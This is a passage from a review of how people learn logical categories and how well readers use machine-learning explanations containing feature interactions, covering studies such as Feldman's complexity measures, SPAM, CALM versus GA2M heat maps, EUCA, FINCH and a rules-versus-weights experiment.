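The number of features that matter explains difficulty better. A learner needs one feature for type I, two for type II and all three for the others. *REFRESH*, a paper on models of categorisation, describes a common explanation of this kind, that type II requires attention to only two of the three features. On this account, a pure interaction between two features can be easier than a function that is mostly main effects but involves three. The number of features does not explain why type VI is harder than types III to V, though, so degree may still matter among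 functions of the same features.

### When type II loses its advantage

Type II is not always easier than type IV. *Phonological Concept Learning* (Moreton, Pater and Pertsova, 2015) reviews experiments in which small changes reduced, removed or reversed type II's advantage. Accuracy on type II fell to the level of type IV or below when learners saw only members of the group, or when the instructions did not mention a rule. The advantage also shrank when the features were harder to put into words, such as speckled and checkerboard patterns instead of black and white, or hard to see separately, such as brightness, hue and saturation.

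Moreton and colleagues invented words whose sounds followed the six types, and pictures with matching structures. In their first two experiments, learners received no feedback, and patterns that depended on fewer features could be harder to learn than patterns that depended on more. Learners did receive feedback in a third experiment, which used only words, but this did not restore the advantage of simple rules.

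One explanation is that people can learn in two ways. They can test explicit rules one after another, which favours type II because a short rule describes it. They can also gradually adjust the weights of many cues, each based on some of the features. This favours type IV because each feature alone predicts the correct group for six of the eight objects, compared with four in type II.

The second kind of learner builds a weighted sum of simple terms. Explanations in a readable class have the same form, but a person who studies a written explanation is probably thinking in explicit rules, while a person who gets used to a model by watching hundreds of its predictions may rely more on cues. Low-degree terms could therefore suit the person who watches predictions better than the person who reads the explanation.

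### The length of the shortest formula

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) proposed that a category is harder to learn the longer its shortest description is. He measured this length as Boolean complexity, the number of times features appear in the shortest formula that defines the category using "and", "or" and "not". If every object is a circle or a triangle, "black and a circle, or black and a triangle" shortens to "black", so its complexity is 1, while "black and a circle, or white and a triangle" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

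Feldman tested 41 types of category with three or four features. People studied pictures of imaginary amoebas sorted into examples and non-examples, with a total study time of five seconds for each object in the smaller group. They then classified all the amoebas from memory. Accuracy fell as complexity rose, and it was higher when the smaller group was labelled as the examples. (Feldman calls this labelling factor "parity", but it is unrelated to parity terms.) Complexity and labelling together explained 50% of the variance in accuracy. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attribute almost 20 percentage points of that to labelling, which leaves about 30 for complexity.

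Feldman's method also missed the shortest formula for 9 of the 41 types, according to *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009). Type III, for example, needs only four mentions ("large and black, or small and a circle") instead of six. That is the same number as type II, although people found type III harder. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, the correct lengths predict difficulty much less well than Feldman's did.

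### Feldman's degree and parity degree

Feldman's second measure, from 2006, looks more like a Fourier expansion. It describes a category by a list of rules that all its members obey. A rule of degree *K* has *K* conditions and one consequence, and Feldman calls the number of rules at each degree the power spectrum. The members of type II obey two rules of degree one, "if it is black, it is not a triangle" and "if it is white, it is not a circle". Type VI needs four rules of degree two, such as "if it is black and a circle, it is not small".

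Feldman's degree differs from parity degree. A rule of degree *K* mentions *K* + 1 features, so Feldman's degree one already involves a pair. A member must also satisfy every rule, whereas parity terms add up and can cancel one another. In the fraud filter, for example, the payments that set off the alarm satisfy three rules of degree zero (the payment is large, it is foreign, it was made at night), but the filter's parity expansion goes up to degree three. Payments that do *not* set off the alarm satisfy a single rule of degree two: if a payment is large and foreign, it was not made at night. Swapping which group counts as the members therefore changes Feldman's spectrum, but not the share of variance at each parity degree.

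Algebraic complexity turns the power spectrum into a single number by giving more weight to rules of higher degree. The scores depend on the weights. With the 2006 weights that Vigo describes, types II, III and IV all score 0. *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features* (Aitkin and Feldman, 2006) weights each rule by the number of features it mentions. Type II then scores 4 and type IV scores 6, in line with the classic order.

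Aitkin and Feldman tested this version on 14 students. The objects came in three colours and three shapes, and the students learned groups of three or four of the nine objects, as well as the reverse groups. They studied each group for 15 or 20 seconds, then classified every object from memory. Accuracy fell as algebraic complexity rose, but complexity explained only 6% of the variance for the groups of three and 11% for the groups of four. This makes the paper's statement that performance "closely tracks" complexity hard to accept.

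However, the comparison with the 50% in Feldman's earlier study is not quite fair. That figure is for average accuracy on each type of category, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. The later regressions have 112 and 140 data points, apparently one per student for each type and labelling, so differences between students count as unexplained variance. The nine types also covered a narrow range of complexity. Even so, the result is a reason not to use such a measure to predict how one particular person will do.

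### Rival accounts

For each feature, Vigo measures the share of a group's members that stay in the group when that feature changes. In type II, the share is 1 for size, because changing an object's size never moves it to the other group, and 0 for colour and shape, because changing either one always does. In types III and IV, all three shares are ½. Vigo's structural complexity is the size of the group divided by 1 plus the square root of the sum of the squared shares. This gives 4/(1 + 1) = 2 for type II and 4/(1 + √¾) = 2.14 for types III and IV.

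This measure is closely related to parity degree. For groups of four out of eight, the three shares add up to 3 minus the average degree of the parity terms, with each term weighted by its squared coefficient. This sum is 1 for type II and 1.5 for type IV, so type II would be harder. Squaring the shares before adding them makes type II the easier one, because squaring favors a category in which one feature does not matter at all.

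Goodwin and Johnson-Laird think that people imagine the possible members of a category and drop details that make no difference. Suppose a disease always involves fever and a rash, with or without a headache. A learner can merge the two possibilities, or mental models, into "fever and rash". The number of models left after all the mergers predicts how hard the category is to learn.

The table compares the measures on the six types. People's order was I, II, then III to V, then VI.

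| Measure | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average parity degree | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| number of parity terms | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Feldman's formula length | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| corrected formula length | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| algebraic complexity (2006 weights) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| mental models | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| structural complexity | 1.66 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.34 | 4.00 |

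Six types are too few to choose between theories, especially as the order of types II and IV can change. On Feldman's larger set of data, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the number of mental models explains 57% of the variance, algebraic complexity about 49% and structural complexity about 42%. They developed the mental-model theory, and they acknowledge that algebraic complexity explains some of the variance that their measure does not. Even the best measure leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, so none is a reliable substitute for testing an explanation on its readers.

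### Which logical operations people use

The length of a formula depends on the vocabulary it is written in. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) illustrates this with exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. "Red or square, but not both" takes a long formula if the vocabulary contains only "and", "or" and "not". If exclusive or is itself a basic operation, the formula is as short as the one for "red or square". Similarly, when designers choose between parity and conjunction terms, they affect which functions have short formulas.

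Piantadosi and colleagues tried to find out which operations people use. They recruited 1,596 people online to learn the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy", which applied to some of the objects in each set they saw. After each answer, the correct labels stayed on the screen. The word had 108 possible meanings, from "circle" to "the same shape as a blue object". The researchers then built learning models with different basic operations and compared how well each predicted people's answers.

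The best match was a vocabulary with more logical operations than it strictly needs, as well as expressions such as "there is an object that…" and "every object…", which refer to a set without listing its members. People found "circle and blue" easier than "circle or blue", and both easier than "circle or blue, but not both". The accuracy scores behind this ranking are hard to compare directly because guessing works better for some meanings than for others, so the conclusions rely on people's individual answers.

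No single basis is likely to match a vocabulary like this. A designer could give up unique weights and add more of these expressions to the list of allowed terms, as Zhang, Ren and Lou did with OR. Readers might then get a shorter explanation in words they already use.

### From learning a rule to reading one

Most of these experiments require people to find a rule, remember it and apply it. People who are shown an explanation don't have to find the rule, and mostly don't have to remember it. Type VI was the hardest to learn from examples, but someone told to check for an odd number of the features "black", "circle" and "large" can apply it at once. The learning results are therefore better evidence about which patterns people notice for themselves than about which ones they can use when the pattern is written down for them.

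People's own descriptions are more relevant to the wording of an explanation. In an experiment Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe, participants worked out how three switches controlled a light and then explained it. Only 2% of their descriptions were the shortest possible formulas of "and", "or" and "not". One person wrote that the light goes on when two switches "are in the same position", which is a parity term of degree two in plain English. Another description was that all the switches are on or all are off. Wording like this made the rule easy, although every theory in the review predicts that it is difficult.

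In parity terms, "all on or all off" is

¼ (1 + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃).

An explanation limited to pairs would express the rule "all the same" for three binary variables exactly, but as three separate interactions. The reader would have to work out that together they mean "all the same". A program could look for such patterns among the terms and print the phrase instead.

People can misunderstand a description even when it is short and has a low degree. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird give the two-feature example "It's red and it's square, or else it's red", where "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true. Most participants thought that a red square fits this description, even though they could read the sentence in full. A red square makes both parts true, so only red objects that are not square fit.

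None of these experiments asked people to add up several weighted terms, which is how a reader gets a prediction from a GA2M or a SPEX explanation. The bar graphs come closest, because they showed numbers and stayed in view, but each description concerned only one pattern of interaction. The University of Queensland's press release says that people faced with too many variables may simplify the task by leaving some out. A reader who did this with the exact formula for "never fails" might ignore the pair's term and conclude that the phrase is unfavourable.

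## How well readers use explanations that contain interactions

A few researchers have given people explanations that contain interactions and checked what the people could do with them. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they tested different abilities. Suppose a model predicts hourly bike rentals from the time and the type of day, with these invented outputs:

| | Working day | Day off |
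|---|---|---|
| 8 am | 460 | 100 |
| midday | 260 | 340 |

A purified GA2M would express this with a constant of 290, one curve for the time (−10 at 8 am, +10 at midday) and one for the type of day (+70 for working days, −70 for days off). It would also have a heat map, with +110 at 8 am on working days and at midday on days off, and −110 in the other two cells. Someone testing readers could ask four different things:

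- What does the model predict for 8 am on a working day?
- How does the prediction change between 8 am and midday?
- Is this explanation easy to use, and do you trust it?
- Does the model do anything wrong?

The heat map helps with predicting the output. For 8 am on a working day, the other terms add up to 350, and the heat map adds the remaining 110 to give the exact output of 460.

But the heat map makes it harder to read off the effect of one feature. Midday has 200 fewer rentals than 8 am on working days and 240 more on days off, but a reader has to combine the time curve with the heat map to see this. The curve alone shows 20 more rentals at midday than at 8 am.

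### Guessing which bird the model chose

Dubey and colleagues tested the first ability on SPAM, their polynomial model, using photographs of birds. They recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each experiment. Participants first studied eight photographs with explanations. The model had assigned four of the photographs to species A and four to species B. Participants then saw five new explanations without the photographs and guessed which species the model had chosen. Each explanation listed the seven most important terms with their positive or negative weights.

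People guessed correctly 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with a linear model and 65% with a deep network explained by LIME, compared with 50% for random guessing. On average, 3.1 of SPAM's seven terms were pairs of attributes, so the pairs apparently didn't deter readers.

The advantage over the linear model is small, about one extra correct answer per 25 guesses. Dubey and colleagues report a p-value of 0.038 from a one-sided test, but their test statistic of 1.666 corresponds to about 0.048. A two-sided test, which also tests whether pairs make explanations worse, would give about 0.1. The evidence for an advantage over LIME is much stronger (p = 0.0002).

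The researchers kept only people who got the first answer right, and scored them on the other four. This filter removes about half of those who are guessing, but also some who understand the explanations. If half the participants guessed and the other half were right 90% of the time, the filter would raise average accuracy from 70% to 76%. That increase is larger than the gap between SPAM and the linear model, and it could differ between types of explanation.

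The groups also saw explanations of different models. If SPAM's choices depended more on its top seven terms than the linear model's choices did on theirs, SPAM's choices would be easier to guess even if people understood both kinds of term equally well.

It is also unclear whether people used the pairs as interactions. Most of the species were easy to tell apart, such as a Baltimore oriole and a Pacific loon, and a pair may have helped just by giving the reader two clues instead of one. Dubey and colleagues tested this by varying the number of terms for SPAM and LIME. Accuracy peaked at seven terms for both, so showing more attributes does not always help. But the test does not fully rule out the extra clue as the explanation, because a longer LIME list adds less important attributes, while a pair can add an important one.

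Dubey and colleagues call pairs the "sweet spot", partly because they concluded that more complex models are harder to interpret in practice. But readers in their experiment did slightly better with pairs than without them, and the experiment did not test triples.

The whole task took three minutes, or about 14 seconds for each of the 13 explanations. People who had longer to study the terms might have done better with all of the explanations.

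### Reading the effect of the hour

The user study in *Interpretability-by-Design* compared two ways of displaying an interaction. CALM shows separate curves for different conditions, while a GA2M uses a main curve and heat maps. In an online survey, 25 unpaid participants used each display to answer questions about the effect of the hour in a bike-rental model. For example, they had to work out how long it takes for the change in hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals.

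| Correct answers | CALM | GA2M |
|---|---|---|
| time needed to lower the prediction by 50 | 40% | 12% |
| other question about changing the hour | 68% | 56% |
| both questions, all 25 participants | 54% | 34% |
| both questions, 13 advanced or expert participants | 65.4% | 30.8% |
| both questions, other 12 participants | 42% | 38% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. People gave ten more correct answers with CALM than with the GA2M, and nine of those ten came from people who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. The study therefore gives little evidence that conditional curves help beginners, although 12 people are too few to rule it out.

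With the GA2M, only three of the 25 people answered the question about 50 rentals correctly. The questions were multiple choice, and guessing among four options would produce about six correct answers, so the heat maps may have led some people to a particular wrong answer instead of just leaving them unsure.

Everyone used CALM first, after instructions on reading its plots and five practice questions about an artificial model. They answered 83.2% of the practice questions correctly. The paper describes no similar practice with heat maps. This probably favoured CALM, but people may also have found the bike questions easier the second time, which would have favoured the GA2M. CALM's developers acknowledge that they did not balance the order or the complexity of the data.

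The questions also suited CALM, which was designed to show a feature's effect in one plot. Nobody had to predict the total number of rentals or judge whether the model was sensible.

But questions about one feature are common, and heat maps can make even a yes-or-no question difficult. For example, CALM's two curves for the hour show that predicted rentals fall every hour from 6 pm to 11 pm. For the GA2M, a computer check found that predictions fell every hour over that period for 97% of the working-day rows and 78% of the rows for days off, which a person could hardly work out from the plots.

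Participants also rated CALM as easier to use and said it made them more confident, but they got 46% of the bike questions wrong with it. Confidence ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether readers understand an explanation.

### Lay readers and heat maps

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied a wider range of displays for *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training. In 2019, they interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area, aged 19 to 73, who had no technical knowledge of AI. Participants considered AI tools for estimating a house price, predicting diabetes risk, driving a car and identifying birds. From cards showing 12 forms of explanation, they chose and ranked the ones they would want.

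Only a few participants could correctly interpret a heat map of two interacting features, and one called it "less accessible to understand". But everyone understood bar charts of feature importance, and participants selected feature importance in 143 of 248 cases.

The bar charts were easy to read, but some people misused them by assuming that the features worked independently or that the most important feature was the best one to change. One participant planned to concentrate on blood sugar and ignore calories because the bar for calories was shorter. Choosing a format by people's stated preferences would favour the bar chart here, even though the chart encouraged a questionable inference.

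Participants did think about interactions. One criticised a curve relating house size to price, because a newer house of 1,000 square feet could sell for much more than an older one of 2,000. Another used the heat map of age and body weight as intended, finding a hypothetical person's position on it and reading off the risk. The problem therefore seems to come at least partly from the display, and not from the idea that two features can interact.

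Participants also wanted to choose pairs of features themselves, and one asked the system to show only the pairs that mattered. This would shorten an explanation without limiting its degree.

Jin and colleagues did not score comprehension or report how many people they meant by "a few". The cards were rough prototypes with some placeholder content. The study is good evidence that designers should not assume the public can read heat maps, but it does not show how much training would help.

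### Adding one feature at a time

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that builds up an interaction in steps. It starts with an ordinary curve, such as average predicted bike rentals by hour. If the user adds "weekend", the tool draws a second curve using only weekend data. If the user then adds "winter", it draws a third curve for winter weekends and highlights the difference from the weekend curve. Older curves disappear, except the original, which stays in grey.

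The reader therefore never has to study a three-dimensional surface. At each step, they mainly compare two curves. This may avoid the limit that Halford and colleagues found, since their graphs required people to relate all the variables at once.

The method achieves this by showing much less of the interaction. In an example about diabetes, the tool shows that exercise lowers predicted risk more for women than for men, that high blood pressure cancels this benefit, and that obesity raises the risk further, especially for women. Sex, exercise, blood pressure and obesity each have two values, which makes 16 combinations. The final curve covers only two of them, so the reader learns about one type of person rather than the whole four-feature term.

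The difference between two points on a curve can also include the effects of features that are not in the plot, because the curves average predictions for real cases similar to the one in question, and those cases may differ in other ways. For example, Kleinau and colleagues note that first-class passengers on the Titanic probably had other advantages that improved their chances of survival.

Five machine-learning experts tested the tool, one of whom had helped the researchers decide what it should do. After a guided introduction with the bike data, they explored a diabetes dataset while thinking aloud. All of them quickly understood the curves for one added feature. Some needed more time and some help when more features were added, but everyone could eventually interpret the result.

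They had the most trouble with an optional view that separates the main effect of a new feature from its interaction with the earlier ones. All five struggled with it, and only three eventually felt they understood it. Even specialists may therefore find it easier to see that two curves differ than to work out how much of the difference comes from interaction. A readable class makes the same separation whenever it lists main effects and interactions as separate terms.

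The experts gave the tool 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which measures their opinion of it. Kleinau and colleagues did not report a score for how accurately the experts read the tool, or compare it with another display. They say that heat maps take significantly longer to interpret than their curves, but they did not measure this.

### One interaction in four forms

The bike example from the start of this section can be written as a product, drawn as a heat map or as conditional curves, or described in words. In the table, *e* is 1 at 8 am and 0 at midday, and *w* is 1 on working days and 0 on days off.

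| Form | What the reader sees | How to find the change from 8 am to midday on a working day |
|---|---|---|
| product term | 340 − 240*e* − 80*w* + 440*ew* | set *w* to 1, which makes the weight of *e* +200, then reverse the sign |
| heat map | two main curves and four coloured cells | add the change in the time curve (+20) to the change in colour (−220) |
| conditional curves | one line for working days and one for days off | choose the working-day line and read a fall of 200 |
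| rule in words | "From 8 am to midday, rentals fall by 200 on working days and rise by 240 on days off" | read the first half |

All four forms are correct, but they make different questions easy to answer. Readers can answer this question fastest from the rule in words, but the rule doesn't give the number of rentals or compare working days with days off at 8 am. The product and the heat map treat both features equally, while the curves and the rule put the time first. A designer who knows which feature people will ask about can therefore choose a more helpful form.

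No study in this section compared all four forms. For *Rules or Weights?*, the most rigorous comparison of rules with weights, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) recruited 340 people online. Participants learned how an AI system classified mushrooms or wines using six features. Some saw a decision tree, whose branches combine conditions on different features, others saw a weighted sum of single features, and a third group saw one or the other at random. In 40 trials they predicted the system's answer, and in another 40 they changed one feature to try to change the answer. The explanation was visible in only some of the trials.

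| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| predict the answer for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| predict the answer for wines, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| change the answer for wines | 26.8% | 43.6% |

The tree's advantage on mushrooms is good evidence that people can use interactions to predict a model's outputs. Higher fidelity cannot explain the advantage, because the researchers selected examples so that each explanation agreed with the AI system 90% of the time. They suggest that the tree did better on mushrooms because the mushroom data were less linear than the wine data and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

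However, people had trouble remembering the trees. When the tree was hidden, accuracy for mushrooms fell from 78.7% to 63.9%, while people who had seen weights did about as well without them. A tree may therefore be better for someone who can keep it on the screen, while weights may be better for someone who has to learn how the model behaves.

The result for changing the answer is harder to interpret because the researchers counted a change as successful only if it altered the AI system's answer, not the explanation's. They found signs that the tree's thresholds for wine did not match the system's, so some people may have read the tree correctly and still failed.

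Participants also had to pass a comprehension test, which excluded another 300 people. The scores therefore come only from the roughly half of recruits who could answer basic questions about the displays.

### Trees with two or three conditions

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also varied the size of the explanations, so their study comes closest here to testing degree directly. Some participants saw trees of depth two, where each path has up to two conditions, and others saw trees of depth three. These trees are functions of degree at most two and at most three, respectively. For weighted sums, the researchers compared three non-zero weights with six.

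Neither change made a statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that three-feature rules are about as easy as two-feature rules. The researchers aimed for at least 20 people per condition, which is too few to detect a small difference reliably, and they did not report the average scores for each depth. A deeper tree also has more branches, so the experiment varied the number of branches along with the degree.

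The way people read trees may explain why the extra condition did little harm. In interviews with 24 students, the researchers found that people compared one feature with its threshold, followed the branch and then checked the next feature. Readers can work through three conditions in a row as three small decisions, without considering how the effect of one feature depends on the other two.

A weighted sum requires arithmetic instead. The researchers built a computer model of how participants reason and fitted it to their answers. For wines, which had large feature values, simulated readers who tried to multiply and add were right only 48.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who learned from experience which features pointed to which answer were right 73.3% of the time. For mushrooms, where the numbers were smaller, approximate arithmetic was right 62.7% of the time, compared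 with 52.8% for learning from experience. How hard a weighted sum is to use therefore depends on the numbers as well as on its degree and length.

### Curves can be hard to read too

An explanation without interactions can still take a lot of effort to read. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effort of reading a GAM by counting visual chunks, which are the sections of a curve between its turning points, so a curve with *n* turning points has *n* + 1 chunks. Straight lines and the bars of a bar chart have their own weights, which the researchers set using reading times.

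Abdul and colleagues' method smooths some curves, replaces others with bars and removes unimportant features. In a study with 398 users, they compared the result with a full GAM and with a short linear explanation. They concluded that their method could reduce mental effort without reducing accuracy, or increase accuracy without adding effort. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) also treats the number of peaks and valleys in a curve as a possible source of difficulty.

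The COGAM study used only explanations of degree one, so it provides no direct evidence about interactions. But it shows why degree alone is a poor measure of effort. A curve with two peaks has four chunks, and a curve with one peak has two. Splitting a bike model's hourly curve into a two-peaked curve for working days and a single-peaked curve for days off would therefore give six chunks. Those could take less effort to read than a single curve with ten turning points, even though the split adds an interaction.

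The count covers neither heat maps nor the effort of choosing the right curve, so a designer cannot yet use it to compare a GA2M with CALM. CALM's developers think that readers can answer questions at a glance from two curves per feature but not from eight. That is plausible, but their user study did not vary the number of curves.

### Finding the model's mistakes

None of these experiments measured whether people could find a mistake in an interaction. Finding such mistakes may be the most important use of a readable model in medicine or lending. Success at the other tasks does not guarantee this ability, because someone who can predict a model's answers perfectly may still not notice that they are unreasonable.

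One view in FINCH compares the model's predictions with the real outcomes. Kleinau and colleagues used it to find that their Titanic model underestimated the survival of 30-year-old women. Three of the five experts used this view or a display of uncertainty to check results in the diabetes data. But such a comparison would not have revealed the asthma problem in the pneumonia model, because that model's predictions agreed with the data.

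Koike compared the three terms of BAM's Titanic model with what is known about the disaster and found them consistent. But Koike was the developer, and the model had apparently learned nothing strange.

Readers who look at features one at a time can also miss a mistake. In the EUCA study, one participant wanted curves for gender, age and ethnicity to check a diabetes model for bias. A model could treat men and women equally on average but treat older women much worse than older men, and the curve for gender alone would not show it. Kleinau and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate single-feature plots to conceal discrimination.

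A better test would be to plant a false interaction in a model and ask specialists to find it. Different groups could see the interaction as a product term, a heat map, conditional curves or a rule in words. Some versions could involve two features and others three. Researchers could count how many people found the planted interaction and how many wrongly rejected a sound one.
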